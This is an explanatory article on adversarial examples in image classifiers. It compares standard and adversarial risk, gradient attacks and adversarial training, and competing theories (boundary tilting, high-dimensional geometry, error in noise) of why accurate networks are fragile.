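# Standard and adversarial generalisation: whether robustness is part of what models are supposed to learn

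## Two ways to measure a model's errors

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving right answers when someone makes small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Standard generalisation is its ability to give right answers on new examples of the kind it learned from. Many models generalise very well but have almost no robustness. For example, an image classifier can label most photographs correctly and still mislabel nearly all of them once an attacker has altered the pixels by amounts too small to see. Some researchers regard this gap as a defect in what the models learned. Others reply that ordinary training is meant only to achieve low average error, so a fragile model may be doing exactly what it was trained to do.

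### The ordinary measure

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "pig". Most image classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function scores each answer against the correct label. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Training uses a smoother loss, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label, so that the training procedure can compute which way to adjust each weight.

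Learning theory assumes a fixed source of examples, the data distribution. It is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y its correct label. The training examples come from this source, and so, by assumption, do the examples that the model will meet later. The number a developer wants to make small is the standard risk:

standard risk = E[ loss(x, y) ]

The E stands for expected value, which here means the model's average loss over all the examples the data distribution could produce, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute this exactly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Developers therefore estimate it by averaging the loss over a test set, examples they kept out of training. If the loss counts errors, standard risk is the ordinary error rate, and standard accuracy is 100% minus that rate.

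### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested the common expectation that a network which recognises a picture will also recognise a copy with imperceptible differences. They took an image, chose a wrong label, and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that made the network output that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, in every network they studied, and the changes were hard or impossible to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every original correctly and every altered copy "ostrich".

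Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so strong that a person could hardly read the digits, yet about half were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Changes computed against one network also caused errors in another. The team split the MNIST training images in half and trained a network on each half. Changes computed against one network, scaled up somewhat, made the other misclassify 43% of the test digits, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same strength.

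In the best-known illustration, from Mądry and Kolter's 2018 tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a network labels a photograph of a pig "pig" with 91% confidence. The presenters then add a pattern that looks like static, multiplied by 0.005. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the network now labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

Security researchers encountered the same phenomenon when they studied how attackers evade detection. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes attacks on detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords in a file's structure. Deleting a keyword can break the file, so the attack only added them. Adding five to ten keywords got malicious files past a linear detector almost every time. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker did not have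 the detector and used an imitation trained on 100 files that the real detector had labelled. The team also specified the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities in advance, in what security engineers call a threat model.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) cites even earlier studies of spam filters, from 2004 and 2005, in which spammers disguised telltale words or inserted words typical of legitimate mail. In all these cases the attacker changes only the inputs to the trained model, not the training data.

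### The adversarial measure

A test set drawn from the data distribution will not reveal this weakness, since nobody has searched for bad changes to its examples. The usual remedy is a second quantity, which Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set beside the standard one:

adversarial risk = E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a single change to the input and Δ is the perturbation set, the set of all changes the adversary may make. The formula takes the largest loss that an adversary who knows the model can cause with any allowed change to an example, and averages it over all possible random draws of the example. Because it takes the worst case only over changes and still averages over examples, one vulnerable photograph in a million would hardly change the result.

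Suppose a classifier labels nine out of ten photographs correctly, so its standard error is 10%. An adversary then finds allowed changes that make the classifier mislabel seven of those nine. The adversarial error counts these seven and the original mistake, so it is 80%. The robust accuracy, the share of photographs still labelled correctly under every allowed change, is 20%.

The photograph the model already misclassified counts as an adversarial error because the allowed changes normally include leaving the input as it is. For the same reason, adversarial risk cannot be lower than standard risk. The formula keeps the original label y after the change, on the assumption that no allowed change turns a pig into something else. Some researchers dispute that assumption and define the risk differently.

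### What the adversary may change

Computing adversarial risk requires specifying Δ. The most common choice for images is an l-infinity limit, which lets the adversary change every pixel by up to a fixed amount ε. An l2 limit instead caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The l-infinity and l2 limits permit different changes to an image. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 stays within an l-infinity limit of 0.1 but moves the image an l2 distance of 2.8. Turning a single black pixel white moves the image an l2 distance of only 1, but changes that pixel by ten times the l-infinity limit.

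Some limits have become conventional. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used an l-infinity limit of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) used the same limits. Much larger limits stop making sense. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can shift each pixel by more than half the range can turn any picture uniformly grey, and no classifier could then succeed.

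The perturbation set Δ can include more than small pixel changes. Slight rotations and shifts of the whole picture also fool image classifiers, though they can alter many pixels a great deal. For the PDF detectors, the sensible set contained any additions that left the file working, up to a maximum number, whether or not they were visible. A robustness figure means very little unless it is reported with its perturbation set, and Tsipras and colleagues say that the right Δ has to be chosen for each domain.

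### How gradients find bad changes

Even a small image can be changed in far too many ways to try them all, so attackers use the gradient, which is also used to train the network. In training, the gradient is the list of rates at which the loss rises as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss also depends on the input, an attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

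*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, used a linear model to explain how changes too small to see can alter a model's output so much. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The worst change under an l-infinity limit moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With 784 pixels, weights of size 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, each pixel lowers the score by only 0.005, but together they lower it by 3.92. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by about 0.14. The paper argued that deep networks behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen.

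Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, follows from this view. In one step, it moves each pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. On MNIST it made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Projected gradient descent, the stronger successor, takes many smaller steps and moves any pixel outside the limit back to the edge after each one. In the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) advise against relying on the one-step method because it works well only where the slope at the starting point accurately predicts the loss nearby.

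### Training against the worst change

The same search can serve as a part of training. Writing θ for the weights, Mądry and colleagues (the 2017 team) stated the aim as a min-max problem:

choose θ to minimise E[ max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is the attacker's problem and the outer part the trainer's. Adversarial training works on them in alternation:

1. Take a batch of training examples, hold the weights fixed, and run projected gradient descent on each input to find a change that does close to the most damage.
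2. Hold those changes fixed, and adjust the weights by an ordinary gradient step to lower the loss on the altered examples.

The procedure then repeats with a new batch and new changes, since changes that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, partly justifies this: under suitable conditions, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst input. Neural networks do not meet the conditions exactly, but in Mądry and colleagues' experiments the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

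On MNIST, their network with ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on unaltered digits and 6.4% under the one-step attack. After adversarial training, it reached 98.8% on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Accuracy was lower on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained network reached 87.3% on unaltered photographs, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty.

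The three CIFAR-10 tests used the same network, with the same true robust accuracy, and differed only in how thoroughly they searched for harmful changes. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack could lower. Training against these attacks also takes a lot of computation, because seven attack steps per example require seven extra gradient computations before each adjustment of the weights.

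### Independence, conflict and worth

Adversarial risk is never below standard risk, so a model with very low adversarial risk must also have low standard risk. Researchers disagree about whether the reverse holds, so that a model with low enough standard risk must also be robust. Mądry and Kolter think it need not be, because adversarial noise is a "needle in a haystack" that barely affects an average over typical inputs. Others think models are vulnerable to this noise because of the ordinary errors that every real model still makes.

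Standard accuracy and robustness can be independent goals without conflicting. Compare the ten-photograph classifier above, with its 10% standard and 80% adversarial error, with a rival that gets only eight photographs right but keeps all eight under every allowed change. The rival's error is 20% on both measures. Anyone choosing between these two must give up some standard accuracy to gain robustness, but the sacrifice is avoidable if some other classifier could achieve 10% error on both. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which very high standard accuracy rules out robustness, but photographs may not resemble it.

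Neither answer determines whether anyone ought to pursue low adversarial risk. Models may lack robustness because ordinary training doesn't require it, but that doesn't make the lack acceptable. Much depends on who would want to alter the inputs and how much harm a mistake would do. A malware detector is built for use against adversaries, while a program that sorts holiday photographs may never be attacked. And if recognising a pig includes recognising it after a change that no person could notice, then robustness was always part of the task, even though the training objective left it out.

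## The view that robustness is a separate goal

One slide in Mądry and Kolter's tutorial shows the formula for standard risk, and the next turns it into adversarial risk by inserting a maximum over changes to the input. Both slides include the remark that lack of robustness is "NOT at odds with what we currently want our ML models to achieve". On this view, developers currently want low average loss on the data distribution. A network can meet that goal and still fail on nearly every altered photograph, because altered photographs contribute very little to the average. Developers who also want robustness have to make it a separate goal.

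Schmidt, Santurkar, Mądry and colleagues (2018) stated this view more exactly in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They wrote that adversarial examples do not conflict with standard generalisation "as long as they occupy only a small total measure under the data distribution". The measure of a set of inputs is the probability that a random draw from the distribution lands in it. They concluded that a robust classifier has to generalise in a stronger sense than an accurate one. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already pointed out that ordinary supervised training does not require the learned function to resist adversarial examples, so developers must add that requirement.

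A single set determines both error rates. Let E be the set of labelled inputs (x, y) that a classifier gets wrong. Then:

standard error = P[ (x, y) is in E ]

adversarial error = P[ some δ in Δ puts (x + δ, y) in E ]

These are Schmidt and colleagues' two definitions in slightly different notation. The standard error is the probability that a random input is misclassified, and the adversarial error is the probability that it is close to a misclassified input. The two can be very different, just as postboxes cover almost none of a city's area yet most residents live a short walk from one.

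Written this way, the small-measure condition holds for any accurate classifier, because adversarial examples are themselves errors and their total probability cannot exceed the standard error. The substantive claim is that E can have very low probability and still contain a point close to almost every input.

### A perfect classifier with no robustness

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier that sorts real numbers into positive and negative. It is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one (a ratio of whole numbers). A number drawn from a continuous distribution is irrational with probability 1, so the standard error is zero. But every interval, however short, contains rational numbers, so an adversary who can shift the input by any amount can always cause an error, and the adversarial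 error is 100%.

The example is a literal version of a comparison that Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. They suggested that adversarial inputs are dense, like the rational numbers, but have such extremely low probability that they almost never appear in a test set.

The same proof works for images, even with only finitely many errors. Suppose each image has 784 pixels, each pixel's brightness varies continuously from 0 to 1, and any single image has probability zero. The adversary may change each pixel by up to 0.1.

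1. Start with a classifier f that labels every image correctly, even after any allowed change. Both its error rates are zero.
2. List all the images in which every pixel has the value 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. There are 5^784 of them, an enormous but finite number, so their total probability is zero.
3. Let g be a classifier that agrees with f everywhere except on the listed images, where it gives some other label.
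4. Draw any image from the data distribution and round each pixel to the nearest listed value. No pixel moves by more than 0.1, so the adversary may make this change. Since f is robust, it gives the rounded image the correct label, and g therefore gives it a wrong one.

The standard error of g is still zero, but its adversarial error is 100%. Altering the listed images in only part of the space would give any adversarial error in between. Low standard risk therefore doesn't limit how high adversarial risk can be.

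This is the best argument for treating robustness as a separate goal, because it does not depend on any shortcoming in training. Both f and g have the lowest possible standard risk, so a developer who wanted only to minimise standard risk would have no reason to prefer one over the other, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

### From isolated points to small regions

No ordinary neural network behaves like g. A network computes a score for each label, and the scores change continuously as the pixels change. If a wrong label scores higher than every other label on one image, it also does so on every image close enough to that one, so each such error is surrounded by a small region of errors. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) tracked a network's answers along the line that its attack takes through input space and found that the errors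 filled continuous stretches of that line. The paper rejects the idea that adversarial examples are scattered through input space like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin add that the analogy doesn't explain why a deep network would learn such a strange rule.

A region, unlike a finite list of points, can have positive probability, so only a weaker statement holds. If two classifiers disagree only on a region of probability p, their standard errors differ by at most p. When p is tiny, their standard errors are nearly equal, but their adversarial errors can still differ by as much as before.

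The image example still works under this restatement if each listed image is widened into a small block, so that g errs whenever every pixel is within 0.01 of a listed value. If pixel brightnesses were random, each pixel would meet this condition with probability 0.1, and all 784 would meet it with probability 10^-784. That probability doesn't apply to real images, which are not random noise, but MNIST digits also fall outside the blocks. Their backgrounds are pure black, and a black pixel has the value 0, which is 0.1 away from the nearest listed value. The widened errors would therefore not reduce accuracy on the original digits, though the adversary could still move every digit into a block.

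Blocks of this kind are still artificial. Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, boundary tilting, produces the same separation with a plain linear classifier. Suppose the data lie in a plane, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and let the classifier report the sign of

x₁ + k·x₂

for some constant k. The second coordinate is zero throughout the data, so k has no effect on accuracy. It does affect where the boundary runs. With k = 0 the boundary is vertical and each class is at distance 1 from it. With k = 99 the boundary has tilted until it almost lies along the data, and the distance is about 0.01. Accuracy is 100% in both cases.

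The data need not be perfectly flat. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data whose variance in one direction is a millionth of that in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but reduces the distance from a typical point to the boundary by a factor of about six.

In experiments with support vector machines, a standard method for fitting linear classifiers, they also found that strong tilting came from too little regularisation, which is a penalty on large weights during training. A suitable penalty removed the strongest adversarial examples. This matters for the view that robustness is a separate goal because the classifier could be accurate with or without the vulnerability, and the developer had to add a penalty to the objective to remove it.

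### The arithmetic of many small changes

According to the linear model in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, random changes rarely cause these errors because they mostly cancel, while deliberate changes add up. An example with round numbers shows how large the gap can be. A linear classifier has 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and it answers "pig" when the total score is positive. A photograph scores 200, and the adversary may change each input by at most 0.1.

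The most harmful change lowers the score by 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000, from 200 to −800. An attacker could make the score negative by changing each input by just over 0.02.

Now let a coin flip decide whether each input moves up or down by 0.1. The sum of the moves has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10,000 = 10, so a change of answer requires a fall of 20 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random quantities, limits the probability of this:

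P(the answer changes) ≤ exp( −200² / (2 × 10,000 × 0.1²) ) = e^-200

That is about one chance in 10^87. No feasible number of random trials would find a harmful change, although an attacker who knows the weights can calculate one immediately.

Tanay and Griffin objected to the 2014 paper's argument that a linear model with enough inputs will have adversarial examples because the damage grows with the number of inputs. They argued that the clean score grows too. To test this, they enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200, about 50 times as many pixels, and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the changes needed to fool them on 99% of the digits looked equally strong to a person.

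Applying their point to the worked case means keeping the average contribution to the clean score at 0.02 per input and varying only the number of inputs:

| Inputs | Clean score | Largest possible drop | Standard deviation of a random change | Upper bound on the chance that a random change flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 | 1 | e^-2, about 14% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 100 | 3.2 | e^-20, about 2 in a billion |
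| 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 10 | e^-200, about 1 in 10^87 |

The largest drop is five times the clean score in every row, so the objection is right that more inputs do not make the classifier easier to fool. However, its weakness becomes harder to find by chance as the number of inputs grows, because the effect of random changes grows only with the square root of that number. The needle-in-a-haystack view relies on this second fact.

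Linearity alone does not make a classifier vulnerable either. Tanay and Griffin made images of 100 × 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise and give each of the 5,000 pixels on the right a weight near 1. Each image is then about 2,500 from the boundary, and changing every pixel by 0.1 can reduce that margin by only about 500. Fooling this classifier takes a change large enough to turn the right half visibly grey. The photograph in the worked case is vulnerable because each input contributes 0.02 on average, less than the 0.1 that the adversary can take away.

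In the 2014 paper, a linear model (logistic regression) trained to separate real 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of digits after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel. The fast gradient sign method finds the exact worst-case change for a linear model, so the 99% error rate does not depend on the quality of the attack's search.

### Three readings of the haystack

"Needle in a haystack" could mean that adversarial inputs are rare in the data, rare among the allowed changes to a single input, or rare among all possible inputs. The slide does not specify which. The phrase "adversarial noise" suggests rarity among changes. But the formula beside it averages over the data distribution, and the argument about standard risk works only if the errors are rare in the data.

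Schmidt and colleagues' condition concerns rarity in the data. Some researchers have doubted that adversarial inputs are rare in this sense. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) models each data point as the centre of a cloud of normally distributed noise and infers that adversarial examples do not lie in regions of especially low probability. This conclusion follows from the assumption about noise, not from measurements of photographs. *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018) recounts evidence from MNIST that a model of the inputs' density could detect some adversarial digits as improbable. It also recounts a proposal that others can exist where density is high.

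A model can make an error at a point of high density and still have a small total probability of error. For example, altering a picture of a cat might produce an image that would be ordinary among pictures of dogs. Classifying that image as a dog adds to the standard error only as often as the data distribution produces it with the label "cat", which may be almost never. Whether "cat" is still the correct label is a separate question about how to define the perturbation set.

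Rarity among changes concerns one photograph and all the ways in which the adversary may alter it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that this kind of rarity can coexist with high accuracy and near-universal vulnerability. They considered two classes spread over two overlapping balls in a space of many dimensions, with a flat boundary halfway between the centres. Take balls of radius 1 with centres 0.1 apart, 10,000 dimensions and uniformly distributed data. Their bounds then give the following:

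- The classifier mislabels fewer than 2 points in a million.
- For more than 99.999% of points, some change of l2 size at most 0.1 flips the answer.
- A random change within the same limit leads to a wrong answer with probability of at most about 3 in 100,000.

In a space with so many dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to the flat slice through its centre. A typical point is therefore about 0.05 from the boundary, well within the adversary's limit. A random change of length 0.1 is spread over 10,000 directions and usually moves the point only about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary. These figures depend on the data being nearly uniform. For less even distributions, each bound includes a factor of A^n, where n is the number of dimensions and A limits how concentrated the data may be. With 10,000 dimensions, even an A of 1.01 would make the bounds useless. The paper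 also extends the results to curved boundaries.

To look for the same pattern in trained networks, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a network on each. They used the gradient to find small changes that fooled the networks, then tested each vulnerable image with 2,000 random changes of the same l2 size, and again at two, five and ten times that size. Their main example, a network that separates aeroplanes from cats, gets 95.2% of test images right. Small adversarial changes fooled it on most images, while random changes ten times as large mostly failed, even when they left the aeroplane hard to make out. These results agree with the theory but could not confirm a probability as small as e^-200, because even if all 2,000 random changes to an image fail, that shows only that harmful changes probably make up less than about 0.15% of changes that size.

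How rare errors are in the data is independent of how rare they are among possible changes to an input. In the tilted example with k = 99, the classifier makes no errors on the data, but if an adversary can change each of the two coordinates by up to 0.1, about 45% of the allowed changes cross the boundary. The reverse happens with a malware detector in use. Harmful alterations may be a tiny share of all possible edits to a file, but they can make up much of what the detector receives because attackers choose them on purpose.

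The haystack image, in which a network is right almost everywhere except for a few bad spots, is wrong for many networks if it is meant to cover all possible inputs. The 2014 paper showed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained on MNIST and counted an error whenever the network gave any digit a probability above one half. The error rate was 98.35%. A network for CIFAR-10 made errors on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images. The paper concluded that such models behave sensibly only on a very thin layer of inputs around the training data. These errors differ from adversarial examples, since noise has no correct digit, but they show that the inputs these networks handle correctly are, if anything, the rare ones.

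In the linear case, the classifier gives the wrong answer everywhere on the far side of a flat boundary, an unbounded region, so the image of a needle also misrepresents the shape of the errors. With changes of 0.1, an attacker can reach this region by pushing slightly more than 60% of the 10,000 inputs in the harmful direction, without having to hit a precise point. Choosing the directions by coin flip pushes about half of the inputs the harmful way, and almost never as many as 60%.

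### What accuracy cannot detect

If a region of errors has probability p, a test set of n independent examples misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. For p of one in a million and 10,000 test examples, that is about 99%. The classifiers f and g differ only on a set of zero probability, so a test set of any size would almost surely give identical results for both. High test accuracy is evidence of low standard risk, but it cannot establish how close the remaining errors are to ordinary inputs.

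Adding random noise to the test images does not solve the problem, as the linear calculation shows. Sutton and colleagues point out that a small margin of safety can make a noise test more misleading. When they simulated two classes that met with no gap, random changes caused errors at a noticeable rate in any number of dimensions. When they left a small gap between each class and the boundary, random changes no longer moved points across it, but deliberate changes still could. A classifier that is only slightly robust may therefore pass a noise test and lead the tester to think it is very robust.

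Training on noisy images has the same weakness. In the 2014 paper, training with random shifts left the error rate under the fast gradient sign method at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, compared with 89.4% after ordinary training and 17.9% after adversarial training. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with large random changes did little for robustness and greatly reduced accuracy. A developer has to search for harmful changes to learn whether they exist or to train against them.

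### What the argument leaves unexplained

The proofs show that an accurate classifier can be vulnerable, but they don't explain why networks trained in the ordinary way nearly always are. In a later lecture, *Machine Learning*, Mądry repeats the needle-in-a-haystack slide and then concedes that an account of "how" and "what" does not explain "why". The open questions he lists include why adversarial changes exist and are so widespread, and why they transfer between models.

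Transfer is especially hard to reconcile with the comparison to rational numbers. If each network's errors were scattered at random through space, we would not expect two networks trained on different images to share them. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the sharing to similar weights. It suggests that networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear classifier that the data would produce, so moving an input in a direction that causes errors in one network also causes errors in the others. In the worked example, a change computed against a second linear classifier would fool the first one as long as their weights had the same sign on more than 60% of the inputs.

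The paper tested the idea by taking adversarial digits made for one network and showing them to a simple linear classifier. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a model with a very different, non-linear design, the figure was 54.3%. The paper claims only that linear behaviour explains a significant part of the transfer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that non-robust features explain both why adversarial examples exist and why they transfer between models. These features are patterns in the data that predict the label well but that small changes can reverse.

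The remaining question is why errors lie so close to almost every example. The function g has such errors by construction. Boundary tilting and the linear calculation show how nearby errors can arise in simple models, but the black-and-white images show that they need not. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) proposes instead that they come from the ordinary mistakes that every real model still makes. It proves that, for one idealised data set, the only way to make adversarial examples less frequent is to reduce the standard error. If photographs were similar, the vulnerability of real networks would come from errors already included in the test error. The zero-probability construction would still be mathematically valid, but it would not describe those networks.

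## The view that vulnerability follows from ordinary error

The claim that adversarial examples are ordinary mistakes relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, where even rare mistakes lie close to almost every input. An attacker only has to find the nearest one, and the remedy would be to reduce the model's error rate.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, argued for this view with an artificial task, simple enough for them to prove how vulnerability depends on the error rate. (The paper also goes by the title *Adversarial Spheres*.)

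### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

The data lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3. Each example is a random point from one of the spheres, and the classifier has to identify which sphere it came from.

The attack moved a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label stayed the same and the data distribution could still have produced the altered point. When an attacker alters a photograph, the correct label might change, or the result might be an image that the data distribution could not have produced.

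Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points, but the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In tests with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors in the trained networks.

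They also trained a simpler network whose decision rule they could write out in full. After a rotation of the coordinates, it computes

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "outer" if the total is above 1. The squares add up to 1 on the inner sphere and 1.69 on the outer one, so the network is right everywhere if and only if every α lies between 1/1.69, about 0.59, and 1. After training on a million points, the network again made no errors on 20 million new ones, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. On a random point the bad coefficients average out. An attacker can move the point towards the coordinates whose coefficients are too large, or too small, until the answer changes.

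With an unlimited supply of new training points, the same network learned 500 acceptable coefficients and had no adversarial examples. This result is the strongest support for the view, because ordinary training on enough data removed the vulnerability. A further run is harder to reconcile with the view. Gilmer and colleagues started the network with 500 acceptable coefficients and continued ordinary training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose sharply, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Greater confidence on typical points reduces the average loss, so training could lower it while increasing the loss on a few rare points.

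### How the error rate limits the distance

The squares of a point's 500 coordinates on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each coordinate is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Nearly all of the sphere's surface therefore lies close to its equator, whichever direction we choose as the pole. This determines how far away errors can be. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong:

1. By a theorem in geometry, the errors are farthest from the other points on average if they all lie in one round cap at a pole.
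2. The coordinate that points towards that pole is roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1/√500.
3. A cap with 1% of the surface begins 2.33 standard deviations above the equator, at a height of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10.
4. A typical point is close to the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error.

For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the limit is approximately

average distance to the nearest error ≤ Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

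where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability μ. The limit applies to every classifier, however it works. It also rises very slowly as the error rate falls. To double the distance from 0.10 to 0.21, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1 in 100 to fewer than 2 in a million.

Gilmer and colleagues compared real networks with this limit by training 60 of them, using three designs and training sets that ranged from 1,000 points to an unlimited supply. The largest design had eight layers and 29 million weights. The measured distances were always close to the maximum the limit allows, so none of the designs had an unusually fragile boundary for its error rate. However, the comparison leaves out the most accurate networks, because their errors were too rare to count in a million samples. The two-layer network described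 above had an error rate below 1 in 10 million. At that rate, the limit would allow a distance of at least 0.23, but the network's errors were closer, at 0.18.

The limit is much looser for MNIST. Handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Gilmer and colleagues drew a flat boundary across the direction of greatest variation and found it could cut off 1% of the digits while staying an average distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary convolutional network (which applies the same small filters all over the image) got 0.7% of digits wrong, and its errors were only 1.3 away on average. An adversarially trained network got 1.4% wrong, and its errors were about 5.0 away on average, though a better attack might find closer ones.

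So the network with twice as many errors had errors almost four times as far away. Its developers had improved robustness without reducing the error rate, which is impossible on the spheres task for networks already at the limit. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this difference and claim only that their conclusion may carry over to other data sets.

### From errors in noise to nearby errors

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made the argument for photographs by measuring a different kind of error, namely how often the network got an image wrong after they added Gaussian noise. This noise shifts each pixel value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation s.

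A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 values. Suppose noise causes an error 1% of the time and the boundary near the image is flat.

1. Only movement at right angles to the boundary can take the image across it.
2. The noise's movement in any single direction is normally distributed with standard deviation s, however many pixels there are.
3. This movement is larger than the distance to the boundary 1% of the time, so the distance is 2.33s.
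4. The total length of the noise is about s × √150,528, or 388s.

The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy. This is in effect the linear calculation from the previous section in reverse. A modest error rate under large random changes implies that a very small deliberate change can cause an error. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image, Ford and colleagues put the ratio at more than 20.

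To test the prediction on neural networks, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate for each image, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. They used images from CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For most images, the distance to the nearest error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. An adversarially trained network differed most from the prediction, with errors farther away than predicted.

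Single images can deviate a lot from the distance expected with a flat boundary. An ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture "miniature poodle", so if the boundary with that label were flat, it would be 0.246 from the picture. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at a distance of 0.189. But an attack free to choose any label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the expected distance. If a flat boundary were that close, the network would have misclassified about 38% of the noisy copies.

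The errors in this argument are ordinary in that no attacker causes them, but most do not count towards standard risk. The data distribution rarely produces heavily noisy photographs, so a network can have very low standard risk and still fail on them. Ford and colleagues say that their results concern accuracy on corrupted images and do not contradict reports that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean ones. A developer who wants to follow their advice has to add a goal beyond low standard risk, and that goal is hard to meet. A network trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images with s = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

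The link between the two kinds of error also has exceptions. On MNIST with Gaussian noise, the adversarially trained network from 2017 was 78.2% accurate, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round pixels towards black or white, which protects against small shifts and produces a decision boundary that is far from flat. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helped with noise and blur but reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest contrast change.

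### Why a flat boundary is the extreme case

Real boundaries may be curved or crumpled, but for noisy images the calculation does not depend on flatness, because of the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. In the familiar isoperimetric inequality, a circular field needs less fence than any other field of the same area. The Gaussian version compares error regions that noise hits equally often, for example 1% of the time. Of these regions, the one behind a flat boundary has the fewest noisy copies of the image within any given distance of it. If the boundary is bent or the region is broken into pieces, at least as many noisy copies lie that close to an error.

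If a classifier has a 1% error rate in this noise, at least half of the noisy copies are within 2.33s of an error, and exactly half are if the boundary is flat. Ford and colleagues estimated these distances for five networks and found them already near the limit. They concluded that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 had increased the distance from noisy images to errors mainly by making errors in noise less frequent.

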